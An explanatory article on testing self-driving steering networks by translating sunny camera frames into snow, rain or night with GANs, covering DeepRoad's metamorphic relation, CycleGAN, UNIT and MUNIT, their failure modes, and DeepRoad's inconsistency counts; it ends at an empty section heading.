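# Testing driving models with GAN-translated weather and lighting

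## Testing driving models by changing the weather in camera images

Weather translation is a method for testing the neural networks that steer self-driving cars. A tester takes ordinary camera frames, usually shot in sunshine, and uses a second neural network to redraw each one as the same road in rain, in snow or at night. The driving model then receives both the original and the translated image. The road bends the same way in both, so the model should predict about the same steering angle, and a large difference may indicate a fault. The second network is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones, while the discriminator is trained to tell them apart. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early version of the method.

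### The oracle problem

A developer typically has hours of sunny driving, with the human driver's steering angle logged for every frame. A model trained on these frames can look close to perfect when tested on others from the same source. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained three steering networks on such data and reported accuracy above 99.9 percent for each. They defined accuracy as one minus the mean squared error, which is generous because squaring shrinks small errors. The developer still doesn't know how the model would steer on the same road in snow, because nobody has recorded a drive there in those conditions.

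Collecting the missing recordings is slow. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) repeats an estimate by Koopman and colleagues for a fleet of one million cars, each driven for an hour a day. If the public will accept one catastrophic failure across the fleet every 1,000 days, the cars must average a billion hours of driving between failures, and demonstrating that on real roads would take several billion hours. The estimate is for driving in general, so a developer who wants separate evidence for snow, rain and darkness also has to drive enough hours in each of those conditions.

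Redrawing sunny frames as snowy ones produces test inputs, but a test also needs a way to decide whether the output is right. Software testers call this an oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. For a program that sorts a list, the oracle is trivial. For a steering network, the usual oracle is a record of what a human driver did, and no human drove through the synthetic snow. Writing down the correct behaviour in advance doesn't solve the problem, because, as *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) points out, a detailed specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

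### Metamorphic testing and the steering relation

Metamorphic testing checks how two outputs relate, so testers don't need to know the correct output for either. *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, proposed the method. It involves building further tests from one that a program has apparently passed, to find errors that the first test could have missed.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sine function. A programmer who has no table of values to check a sin(x) routine against can still test it using the identity sin(−x) = −sin(x). If the routine's results for 0.7 and −0.7 are not negatives of each other, allowing for rounding, it has a bug. The identity sin(x + 2π) = sin(x) gives another test starting from 0.7.

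A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Its general form is p(f(x)) = g(p(x)), where p is the program, f is a known change to the input, and g is the corresponding change expected in the output. For the first sine identity, f and g both flip the sign. For the second, f adds 2π and g leaves the output unchanged.

Violating a relation reveals a fault, but satisfying it doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a broken routine that returned 0 for every input would satisfy both identities. The check also depends on the relation being true. The sine identities are mathematically proven, but a rule about driving has no comparable guarantee, and Chen, Cheung and Yiu already warned that their method generally requires knowledge of the problem domain.

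For driving, Zhang and colleagues let f be the change of weather and let g do nothing. If i is a source image, τ(i) its translation and M(i) the steering angle that the model predicts, the strict relation is M(τ(i)) = M(i). They then abandon exact equality, which Zhang and colleagues call "too strong to be practical", because a slightly different angle may be just as safe. The working version is

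|M(i) − M(τ(i))| ≤ ε

where ε is the error bound, the largest difference that the tester tolerates. A pair of images that breaks this rule is an inconsistency, and a model's score is the number of such pairs in a recording. Say a model answers 2 degrees for the sunny frame and 15 for the snowy one. The gap of 13 degrees counts as an inconsistency under a bound of 10 degrees and vanishes under a bound of 20, so a count means little without its bound. The size of the bound is open to argument, and so is the premise that a car should steer the same way in snow.

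Like the sine routine that always returns zero, a model that always steered straight ahead would pass every weather test, because changing the weather would not change its steering. The tests measure only consistency, so a model that passes them can still drive off the road.

### The steering models and the Udacity recordings

The models in these studies are simpler than a complete self-driving system. They take camera images and return a steering angle, but don't control braking or acceleration. This approach is decades old. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes two early examples, Dean Pomerleau's 1989 road-following network ALVINN and a later project called DAVE, which used a small radio-controlled car. Both learned from camera images recorded together with a human's steering commands.

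Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, scaled this up at the chip maker NVIDIA under the name DAVE-2. Their network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. It takes one image from a front-facing camera and outputs the inverse of the turning radius, which passes smoothly through zero when the car goes straight. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the output close to the human driver's steering. After training on about 72 hours of driving data, the network steered the car roughly 98 percent of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

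NVIDIA's drivers collected those hours in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and by night. Academic testers generally worked with open-source copies of the design, which they trained on much sunnier data. Pei and colleagues used three of these copies. One replicates the original architecture, another removes its first normalisation layer and changes how the weights are initialised, and the third has fewer layers and adds dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. If such a copy swerves in synthetic snow, we therefore learn very little about the network NVIDIA put on the road.

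The sunnier data came from Udacity, an online education company that ran a public competition in 2016 to predict steering angles from camera images. A camera behind the windshield filmed the road while the car logged the human driver's steering. Zhang and colleagues list 33,805 training frames and two test episodes of 15,212 and 5,614 frames, and class the weather in all of them as sunshine. Both test episodes show highway driving, with visible changes in lighting and road conditions. According to Tian and colleagues, the largest steering angle in the data is 25 degrees to either side. An error bound of 10 degrees is therefore a fifth of the range from full left to full right.

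The competition also left behind trained models that anyone could download, and Zhang and colleagues chose three of them.

- Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion in the image from frame to frame, and feeds it to a convolutional network, the standard type of network for images.
- Chauffeur uses a convolutional network to extract features from each frame, then passes the features of the previous 100 frames to a recurrent network, a type that carries information forward through a sequence.
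- Rwightman's internal details are not public. That does not matter for this kind of test, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

Autumn and Chauffeur both placed above Rwightman in the competition. Both also depend on more than one frame, which complicates the test because the translator converts each frame separately. If the snow it draws flickers between neighbouring frames, Autumn's optical flow may register the flicker as motion. Part of the difference in steering could then come from the flicker rather than from the snowy conditions.

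### Patches, fog filters and drawn rain

DeepXplore altered road images to find steering errors before Zhang and colleagues did. It solves the oracle problem by comparing models with each other. It changes an image step by step, following the gradient (the direction in which a small change has the most effect), until networks trained for the same task give different outputs for it. The search is also designed to activate as many of the networks' internal units as possible.

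Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change: making the whole image brighter or darker, covering part of it with a small rectangle, and scattering tiny black rectangles over it to imitate dirt on the lens. From 2,000 starting images, they found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three driving networks using brightness changes alone. In one example, a network correctly turns left on the original image but turns right, into the guardrail, when the image is slightly darker. However, the approach needs several models for the same task, and it would miss any error that they all share.

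DeepTest needs only one model because it replaces DeepXplore's ensemble of models with a set of inputs that should all lead to the same output, according to The Morning Paper's blog summary, *DeepTest*. Tian and colleagues used nine image transformations: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blurring, fog and rain. They created the fog and rain by combining Adobe Photoshop filters. Their relation differs slightly from the later one in DeepRoad. It compares the model's prediction for the altered image with the human driver's angle for the original, and allows a squared error of up to a set multiple of the model's usual squared error.

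Some of these transformations fit the relation badly. A rotated or shifted picture of a road is also what the camera would see if the car had drifted out of position, in which case the car should steer back. When Bojarski and colleagues trained DAVE-2 on such pictures, they changed the steering label so that the car would recover its position within two seconds. Tian and colleagues conceded that the correct angle can vary widely after a large rotation, and they filtered out simple transformations that raised a model's average error too much. Fog and rain fit the relation better because they don't change the geometry of the road.

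They also produced most of the findings. At the settings that Tian and colleagues highlight, DeepTest flagged 6,339 errors across three Udacity models (Chauffeur, Rambo and Epoch). Fog accounted for 4,448 of these and rain for 741. Rambo in fog alone accounted for 4,112, close to two thirds of the total. The researchers checked the flagged cases by hand and rejected 130 as false alarms, but they judged whether the model's steering was in fact safe, not whether the fog looked like fog. They admitted that their rain and fog might not be exactly reproducible in reality, given factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the drops.

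This was Zhang and colleagues' main complaint. They wrote that DeepTest's fog appears to come from dimming the whole picture and mixing in a smoke effect, whereas real fog varies in density with depth, so a nearby car stays fairly clear while the far end of the road disappears. DeepTest's rain is a group of lines drawn over a dry scene, but real rain wets the camera or the windshield and blurs the image. They also objected to the patches and black holes in DeepXplore's images, which is less fair, because Pei and colleagues meant those to represent dirt or a deliberate obstruction, not weather.

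The objection matters because, if the fog is unlike any fog a camera will ever record, nobody can tell whether a result like Rambo's 4,112 reflects a fault in the model or in the test. For some conditions, there was no filter at all. Snow changes the texture of a road and the look of a tree differently, and Zhang and colleagues argued that no simple rule for altering pixels could do both. A GAN would learn the changes from photographs of real snow.

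### Yu and Li's corner cases

In January 2018, a month before the DeepRoad preprint, Yu and Li presented *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* at ASP-DAC, a conference on chip design automation. They generated rare test conditions with CycleGAN, a GAN that learns to convert images between two conditions without matching pairs of the same scene. In their talk, they gave rain, fog and night as examples of conditions worth synthesising, but their experiment dealt with heat, which degrades the camera's image, and a stop sign detector.

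Yu and Li tested whether synthetic images could substitute for a large test set. The detector's overall false-positive rate was 5.51 in 10,000 on 164,000 high-temperature images, but a misleading zero on a small set of 2,000. When they added 162,000 synthetic images to the small set, the estimate rose to 3.72 in 10,000, about two thirds of the rate on the large set. The true-positive rate was 93.64 percent in all three cases, so the synthetic images made no difference to it. A physical model had generated the effect of heat in the high-temperature images used for comparison, so these were not photographs from hot cameras.

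Yu and Li therefore tested a driving component with GAN-made images before DeepRoad. They estimated how often a detector fails over a whole set of images, but did not compare its output on a source image with its output on the translation. Their work therefore does not contradict DeepRoad's narrower claim to be "the first GAN-based metamorphic testing approach" for driving scenes in different weather.

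### The procedure in four steps

DeepRoad's version of the test runs as follows.

1. Train a translator. The tester gathers one collection of sunny frames and another in the target weather, and trains a GAN to convert between them. The two collections need not show the same roads.
2. Translate the recording. The trained network redraws every sunny frame in the new weather. If it works as intended, the road and its surroundings keep their shape.
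3. Run the driving model on both images. It predicts one angle for the source image and another for the translated image. This is a single-frame test: the images are already stored, so a bad prediction never carries the car anywhere. Bojarski and colleagues, by contrast, let DAVE-2's commands move a simulated car, and shifted each following frame to match its new position.
4. Compare the two angles. If they differ by more than the error bound, the tester records an inconsistency.

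## How unpaired translation networks change weather and lighting

Testers use unpaired translation, which trains a network on a separate collection of frames for each condition, because matching pairs of road photographs hardly exist. Pix2pix, an earlier translation network, needs such pairs. For weather, each pair would show one view in sunshine and in snow, and training would adjust the network until its output for the sunny photograph matched the snowy one. A tester could drive the same route in July and again in January, but the traffic, parked cars, leaves and exact camera position would differ, and the network would learn those differences along with the snow.

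Separate collections of sunny and snowy images don't determine which snowy image belongs to which sunny one. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) point out in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* that infinitely many pairings are compatible with the same two collections, so a network needs extra assumptions to find the right one. A wrong pairing could invalidate a steering test. Suppose both collections show empty single-track roads, half of them bending left and half right. A translator that added snow and also flipped every frame left to right would produce a convincing snowy collection, but the correct steering angle for each original frame would have the wrong sign for its translation.

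### CycleGAN

In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) assume that a translation should be reversible. If one network turns a sunny frame into a snowy one, a second network should turn it back into the original frame.

Call the sunny collection X and the snowy one Y. CycleGAN has a generator G that converts X to Y, a generator F that converts Y to X, and a discriminator for each collection. The snow discriminator, D_Y, receives real snowy photographs and the outputs of G, and gives each one a probability of being real. The adversarial loss for this half of the system is

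L_GAN(G, D_Y) = 𝔼_y[log D_Y(y)] + 𝔼_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

where 𝔼 denotes an average over a collection. Training adjusts D_Y to make the sum as large as possible and G to make it as small as possible. If D_Y gives a translated frame a 10 percent chance of being real, that frame contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. If G improves until D_Y gives it 50 percent, the contribution drops to log 0.5, or about −0.69. F and D_X have a loss of the same form for sunny images.

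Nothing in this loss compares G(x) with x, so G could satisfy D_Y with snowy roads that have no connection to the input. The cycle-consistency loss supplies the connection:

L_cyc(G, F) = 𝔼_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + 𝔼_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The double bars stand for the total absolute difference between pixel values. The full objective is

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ L_cyc(G, F)

and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10 throughout. To make training more stable, they also replaced the logarithms with squared errors.

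"Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks" measures what each part of CycleGAN's loss contributes. It uses Cityscapes, a set of street photographs paired with label maps, in which colours mark road, cars, trees and so on. The network trained without the pairings, which were used only to score it. When it turned photographs into label maps, CycleGAN labelled 58 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 10 percent for the cycle loss alone and 53 percent for the adversarial loss alone. This measure is lenient, since the adversarial-only version scored 53 percent despite producing the same map for every photograph. A stricter measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over all classes. CycleGAN scored 0.16 on it, against 0.32 for pix2pix, which had trained on the pairs.

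Some of CycleGAN's errors were systematic. For example, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, which doesn't increase the cycle loss if the return network swaps them back. Likewise, a network that mirrors every frame when adding snow can have a cycle loss of zero if the return network mirrors it back.

The design of the generators probably keeps the road in place. Zhu and colleagues had little success with tasks that require a change of shape, such as turning dogs into cats, and suggested that their generators are better suited to changing colour and texture. This weakness is useful for weather testing because a network that is bad at moving things will tend to leave a bend in the road where it was, although the losses don't measure whether the bend has moved.

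CycleGAN's adversarial and cycle-consistency losses can allow unintended changes in lighting. When trained to turn Monet's paintings into photographs, the network often rendered daytime scenes as sunsets. Adding an identity loss reduced this problem by penalising the generator, G, for altering an image that already belongs to the target collection. A tester who asks for snow and also gets a lower sun has changed two conditions, and can't attribute a difference in steering to either one.

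### UNIT

Liu and colleagues assume instead that a sunny and a snowy photograph of the same scene share one underlying description, which a network can compute from either photograph. In their example, the description is a car in front and trees at the back. The generator for sunny images then makes the trees lush green, and the generator for rainy images makes them dark green.

Their network, UNIT, has an encoder, a generator and a discriminator for each condition. Encoders E1 and E2 turn images into codes in a common space, the shared latent space, and generators G1 and G2 turn codes back into images. To translate a sunny frame x1 into snow, UNIT combines the encoder for sunshine with the generator for snow:

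x2 = G2(E1(x1))

Training uses three losses for each condition. One belongs to the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes an image, adds random noise to the code and then rebuilds the image from it:

L_VAE1 = λ1 KL(q1(z|x1) ‖ p(z)) − λ2 𝔼[log p_G1(x1|z)]

q1 is the distribution of codes that the encoder and the noise produce for x1. The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q1 for differing from a standard Gaussian distribution p(z). The second penalises errors in G1's reconstruction of the sunny frame, and under the paper's assumptions it reduces to the absolute difference between pixels. Liu and colleagues set λ1 to 0.1 and λ2 to 100. The GAN loss has the same form as CycleGAN's and applies to translated images. The cycle loss penalises differences between x1 and G1(E2(G2(E1(x1)))), the frame after a round trip through snow, and again penalises codes that stray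 from the Gaussian.

The two encoders share the weights of their final layers, and the two generators share the weights of their first layers, to push both conditions towards one code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weight sharing alone doesn't guarantee matching codes for matching scenes, so they also rely on adversarial training. They tested weight sharing and the cycle loss on satellite photographs with known maps, counting a pixel as correct if its colour was within 16 levels of the true value. Accuracy was 56.9 percent without weight sharing, which reduces UNIT to CycleGAN's design, 56.8 percent without the cycle loss, and 60.0 percent with both. Weight sharing and the cycle loss were therefore about equally useful.

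A sunny frame might show a lane bending left past a tree, the tree's shadow across the asphalt, and a grey car driving ahead.

1. E1 encodes the frame. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the published design produces a grid of 160 by 120 positions with 512 numbers at each, roughly ten times as many numbers as the image itself contains. The bend, the tree and the car keep their places in this grid. Very little has to disappear at this stage apart from fine detail that the noise drowns out. G1 must be able to rebuild the sunny frame from the same code, so the code needs to hold the shadow and the blue of the sky as well, or enough for G1 to fill them in.
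2. G2 draws a snowy image from the code. If the snowy collection consists mostly of overcast days, the adversarial loss pushes G2 to drop the shadow and the blue sky. It should keep the bend, the tree and the car, because the return trip has to restore them.
3. G2 also has to invent the snow. The sunny frame contains no information about how deep it lies, whether tyres have cleared two dark tracks or whether the car has a white roof. G2 fills all this in from regularities in the snowy photographs.

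The details a network invents when it translates an image could take many forms, but UNIT produces roughly one version for each image. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation. Because DeepRoad uses UNIT, it can test a driving model on only one version of snow for each frame.

For their own street scenes, Liu and colleagues took frames from driving videos recorded in different cities on different days: 86,165 sunny or daytime frames, 28,915 rainy, 36,280 at night, 6,838 in summer and 6,044 in snow. The paper shows sample translations, which look convincing, but gives no score for the street scenes, so we don't know how often UNIT produced a bad translation.

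### MUNIT

MUNIT splits the code in two so that one scene can have many versions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, call the parts the content code c, which both conditions share, and the style code s, which is specific to one condition. By content they mean the spatial structure of the image, and by style the way it is rendered. Translation from sunshine to snow takes two lines:

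(c1, s1) = E1(x1)

x2 = G2(c1, s2)

The program draws the style s2 at random from a standard Gaussian distribution rather than taking it from the sunny frame, so another draw gives a different snowfall on the same road. It can also get s2 by running E2 on a real photograph of the snow that the tester wants to copy.

The adversarial loss again compares translated images with real ones from the target collection. Three reconstruction losses keep the codes meaningful. Writing (c′, s′) = E2(G2(c1, s2)) for the codes that E2 recovers from the translated image, they are, before averaging,

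- ‖G1(c1, s1) − x1‖₁ for the image: content and style together must suffice to redraw the source image.
- ‖c′ − c1‖₁ for the content: it must be possible to recover the scene from the translated image.
- ‖s′ − s2‖₁ for the style: it must also be possible to recover the drawn style, so G2 can't ignore it.

Huang and colleagues left out strict cycle consistency because, as they prove, it would limit the translator to one output for each input. Their losses imply a weaker version, in which translating an image and then translating it back restores the original only if the second translation uses the original image's style.

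MUNIT's outputs varied much more than those of UNIT or CycleGAN. Huang and colleagues had the networks turn outline drawings of shoes into photographs, then used the internal features of an image classifier to measure how different two outputs for the same drawing look. The average distance was 0.109 for MUNIT, 0.011 for UNIT and 0.010 for CycleGAN, compared with 0.293 between real photographs of shoes. Feeding random noise into CycleGAN raised its figure only to 0.016, and removing the style loss from MUNIT lowered its figure to 0.070. For streets, they show only examples, including winter scenes with different amounts of snow made from one summer image.

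The sunny frame with the bend and the tree takes a different path through MUNIT.

1. The content encoder turns the frame into a grid, as in UNIT, but its layers also apply instance normalisation: for each channel of the grid, they subtract the mean over the whole image and divide by the standard deviation. This removes much of the overall look of the frame and leaves the pattern of where things are.
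2. The style encoder averages its features over all positions and produces a single vector, s1. This may describe bright light and saturated colours, but it has no map attached. The translator then discards s1.
3. The program draws s2. One draw might stand for a thin cover under a white sky, another for heavy snow at dusk.
4. G2 combines c1 with s2. A small network converts s2 into two numbers for each channel, γ and β, and the generator rescales the channel h with them: AdaIN(h) = γ (h − μ(h)) / σ(h) + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel. The bend should survive from c1. The amount of snow can come from s2, but since γ and β are the same at every position, s2 can't specify snow on the left verge and bare asphalt on the right. G2 has to work out such details from the content code.

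The testing tool TACTIC uses this translator and searches its style codes for the weather in which a driving model makes the most errors. Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* that a single rain style may mix light effects, the amount of rain, cloud patterns and more. No single number in the style code controls rainfall.

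The content code of a road scene ideally holds the road layout, lane positions, vehicles, signs, pedestrians and buildings (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024, *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes content as the part of an image that carries its label. If that held exactly, every MUNIT translation would preserve the correct steering angle.

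Nobody specifies what the network should treat as content. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (2020) observes that MUNIT places no strict constraints on its codes, and that the split between content and style results from the architecture and the training losses. This split can allow translation to change shapes that matter. When Huang and colleagues translated house cats into big cats and dogs, the animals kept their pose but changed shape considerably. This is acceptable for animals, but a road that kept its general direction while its curve tightened slightly would look just as plausible and need a different steering angle.

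### Features copied from the target collection

All three networks have an adversarial loss, which falls when the translated images as a group resemble the target collection. Snow affects this loss in the same way as any other difference between the collections. Say 80 of 100 sunny frames contain another car, but only 20 of 100 snowy photographs do, because fewer people drive in a snowstorm. A translator that matched the snowy collection perfectly would have to remove the cars from at least 60 of the sunny frames. If the snowy photographs came from narrow country roads and the sunny ones from a highway, the loss would similarly push the translator to narrow the road. Zhang and colleagues took their snowy and rainy images from YouTube videos, so their collections differed in more than the weather.

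The clearest demonstration comes from medicine. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, translated brain scans between Flair and T1, two types of magnetic resonance image that show the same tissue with different contrast. They used 1,700 synthetic scan slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 aside for testing. For CycleGAN, they kept the share of Flair training slices with tumours at 50 percent, varied the share of T1 training slices with tumours from 0 to 100 percent in eleven steps, and trained a new network at each step.

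The share of translated test scans that a separate classifier labelled as having tumours rose with the share of tumour slices in the T1 collection, although a correct translation would leave the number of tumours unchanged. CycleGAN removed tumours from the scans of sick patients when the T1 collection was entirely healthy, and added tumours to scans of healthy brains when every T1 slice had one.

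For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained two other networks on matched pairs of scans. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the source image together with the output. Its tumour counts were steadier, but its pixel errors still varied with the make-up of the training data. The other network minimised the pixel difference from the true T1 scan. It showed the least bias, and failed mainly when it had trained without any tumours and was then given a scan that contained one. Unpaired weather translation can't use either method, because both need matched pairs.

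The classifier that counted the tumours was only about 80 percent accurate, and Cohen and colleagues call the extreme cases a caricature. They didn't test driving models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject of the images. They could also compare the translations with true T1 scans, which no one can do for a sunny frame redrawn in snow. They warn against interpreting translated images directly, as a doctor would, but say they don't object to using them as extra training data. A weather test is closer to the doctor's case, since it assumes that each translated image still shows what the source image showed.

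The effect on a steering test depends on which feature changes. A shifted lane edge alters the correct steering angle, but a missing distant car seldom does. Choosing better training photographs would not remove the problem. Real snow covers lane markings and keeps cars off the roads, so even a carefully matched collection would teach the network to erase some of what a driving model uses.

### Information hidden in the pixels

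The cycle loss should limit this kind of damage, provided that the translated image stores the information needed to rebuild the original in a form that people can see. In that case, if the snowy image had lost the lane markings, the return network couldn't put them back in the right place, and the loss would rise.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN can reconstruct details that are not visible in the translated image. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then converted photographs into maps and back. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The same area was plain grey on the map, yet the dots returned exactly in the reconstructed photograph. Amplifying the map's contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

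They then altered the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too weak to notice, changed the reconstructions almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving a map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise smoothed across neighbouring pixels did little harm. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint pattern rather than the visible map.

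Chu and colleagues explain this by the imbalance between the two collections. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, since a map doesn't record details such as the colour of a roof, but the cycle loss still penalises any difference between the original photograph and its reconstruction. Snow creates a similar imbalance by covering road texture, markings and kerbs. The cycle loss can be low because the snowy image shows the road clearly, or because the image encodes the road in an invisible pattern.

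Chu and colleagues didn't test driving models either, and they worked only with CycleGAN. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) reports the same behaviour in UNIT, the network DeepRoad uses, and illustrates it with street frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto that CycleGAN and UNIT had turned into label maps. The paper proposes two defences, one of which adds noise during training so that a faint pattern can't carry the information, and finds that both reduce the hidden signal and improve the translations. MUNIT's content loss may allow the same behaviour, because E2 could recover the content code from a faint pattern as easily as from a visible kerb.

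In a weather test, the driving model receives the hidden pattern as part of the translated image. The pattern might disturb the model's prediction in a way that real snow would not, creating a false inconsistency. It might also let the model detect a lane line that the snow appears to cover, which would hide a real weakness. There is no direct evidence for either effect, but one simple check, given the JPEG result, is to compress both the source and translated images, run the driving model again, and see whether the gap between the two predicted angles changes much.

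### Flicker between frames

The losses of CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT don't compare one frame of a video with the next, so the snow in consecutive frames can differ even when the view of the road has barely changed. Huang and colleagues name video as future work.

Random sampling is one reason translated weather can change from frame to frame. In MUNIT, drawing a new style for each frame would change the weather many times a second. To prevent this, Li and colleagues describe drawing one style and using it for every frame in the test set. UNIT adds new noise to each code, but repeated translations of one image seem to come out almost identical, judging by its very low variety score on the shoe drawings.

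The invented details are harder to control. Between two frames, the car moves forward perhaps a metre and every pixel shifts slightly. If the generator was close to the boundary between drawing snow and bare grass on a patch of verge, that shift can make it switch from one to the other. A fixed style doesn't prevent this, because the style doesn't specify what to draw on each patch.

Flicker can make a steering model that takes single frames exceed the error bound on one frame but not the next, because a patch of snow appears and then disappears. An inconsistency that persists over many neighbouring frames therefore deserves more weight than an isolated one. Flicker also gives Chauffeur, which carries information through 100 frames, a history that no real camera could have recorded. All the scores in the three papers are for still images, so they don't measure flicker.

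### Why night is harder than a change of colour

A filter can make a sunny frame darker and bluer, but it doesn't add the sources that provide most of the useful light at night. In a real night scene, street lamps and windows are lit, oncoming headlamps glare, tail lights glow red, and the car's own headlights illuminate the nearest stretch of road and leave the rest dark. Road signs reflect this light, and wet asphalt reflects it in long streaks.

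A daytime frame contains none of the lamplight needed for a night scene. The translator has to recognize unlit lamps, make them appear lit and brighten the ground beneath them, while removing the shadows cast by the sun. In MUNIT, the style code can describe the general glow of a lit street, but it applies to the whole image, so the positions of the lamps have to come from the content code. The content code may retain little information about a lamp that was only a few grey pixels against a bright sky.

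The lights also have to be consistent with each other. A beam should start at a headlamp, spread with distance and stop at the back of the next car, and a reflection should lie below its source. These relationships depend on the scene's three-dimensional layout, but none of the networks receives depth information. CycleGAN's discriminator classifies overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, a little over a quarter of the width of a 256-pixel image, so it can detect a badly drawn lamp more easily than a misplaced reflection. MUNIT's discriminators work at several scales to improve the overall structure, but they too assess only whether an image resembles the photographs in the collection.

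Liu and colleagues found that translation is usually harder in the direction that adds detail, such as night to day. Day to night should therefore be easier, because darkness hides most of the scene and the network can leave it out. The network still has to add lights, however, and these may matter most for a driving model, because a bright streak in the wrong place can look like a lane marking.

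## DeepRoad: one fixed translation for each image

UNIT draws only one version of snow or rain for each frame, so a tester can't use DeepRoad to check how the steering would change in lighter snow or heavier rain. Zhang and colleagues first described the experiment in a February 2018 preprint. The version they published that September has the same results and adds an input validator, a component for recognising unfamiliar images while the car is driving.

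### Snow and rain from two videos

Zhang and colleagues took sunny images from the Udacity recordings and 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube. To get varied frames, they used only videos longer than 20 minutes and skipped neighbouring frames that looked nearly the same. They cropped all images and resized them to 320 by 240 pixels. They don't say how many sunny frames they used to train UNIT.

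The preprint's references list one video for each condition. The snow comes from a 29-minute video titled "Driving on snow Greenville, NC 1-4-2018 at 7:00am". The rain comes from "Rain on a car roof 1 hour ASMR", which seems to be a recording for relaxation.

UNIT therefore learned snow from one drive with one camera, at seven o'clock on a January morning, and may have copied the time of day along with the weather. Zhang and colleagues remark that one of their snowy images has a rather dark sky and light in front of the car, and they count the light as a success. The early hour would explain both. If so, the test changes the daylight as well as the snow.

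Zhang and colleagues removed by hand the frames of the rain video that showed wipers crossing the windshield, because they might have spoiled the translated images. But the camera in the Udacity car also sat behind the windshield, so in real rain it would have filmed the wipers too. DeepRoad's rain images therefore leave out a moving black bar that a steering model would have to cope with.

### The inconsistency counts

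Zhang and colleagues ran the Udacity models Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman, without retraining, on the source and translated images. A pair of images counts as an inconsistency if a model's steering angles for the two differ by more than the error bound. They counted the inconsistencies at four bounds.

| Weather | Model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
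| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Each count includes those to its right, because a deviation of more than 40 degrees also exceeds the three smaller bounds. The difference between two adjacent columns is the number of deviations between their bounds. For example, 2,734 of Chauffeur's 4,839 inconsistencies in snow were between 10 and 20 degrees.

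The counts can't be converted into failure rates, because it isn't clear how many frames Zhang and colleagues tested. They say only that the counts are for the Udacity dataset, which could mean both test episodes, one of them, or the training frames as well. Autumn's 11,635 inconsistencies in snow outnumber the frames in the shorter episode, so they can't have tested that episode alone.

A high count of inconsistencies doesn't necessarily mean many separate faults, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical. At 20 frames per second, a model that misjudged a single bend for 15 seconds would add 300 inconsistencies to its total. Zhang and colleagues report thousands of "inconsistent behaviors", but don't say how many stretches of road these came from.

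The models rank in the same order in snow and rain at every error bound, with Autumn having the most inconsistencies and Rwightman the fewest. The gaps between them vary a lot. At 10 degrees, Chauffeur has about 14 times as many inconsistencies as Rwightman in snow, but only 54 more in rain. The error bound can also affect which weather is harder. Rwightman has more inconsistencies in rain than in snow at 10 degrees, but fewer at 20, 30 and 40.

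Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can measure how robust different models are. They note that Autumn and Chauffeur both beat Rwightman in the Udacity competition but were less consistent in bad weather. They suggest that such a model might work perfectly on a sunny day but hit the kerb or an oncoming car in rain or snow. That goes further than a single-frame test can support, because no car moved and the test did not show whether the next prediction would have corrected the error.

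Rwightman's low counts could also mean that its predictions barely depend on the images. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the predictions for translated images with the human driver's steering angles, as Tian and colleagues did in DeepTest, but they report no such comparison.

The experiment also lacks a control for the translator. UNIT can encode a sunny frame and redraw it as a sunny frame, which changes the image slightly but keeps the weather the same. If Autumn's steering also jumped on these redrawn frames, the cause would be UNIT's processing and not the snow. Subtracting such cases would have given a better estimate of the weather's effect.

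### Autumn's extreme deviations

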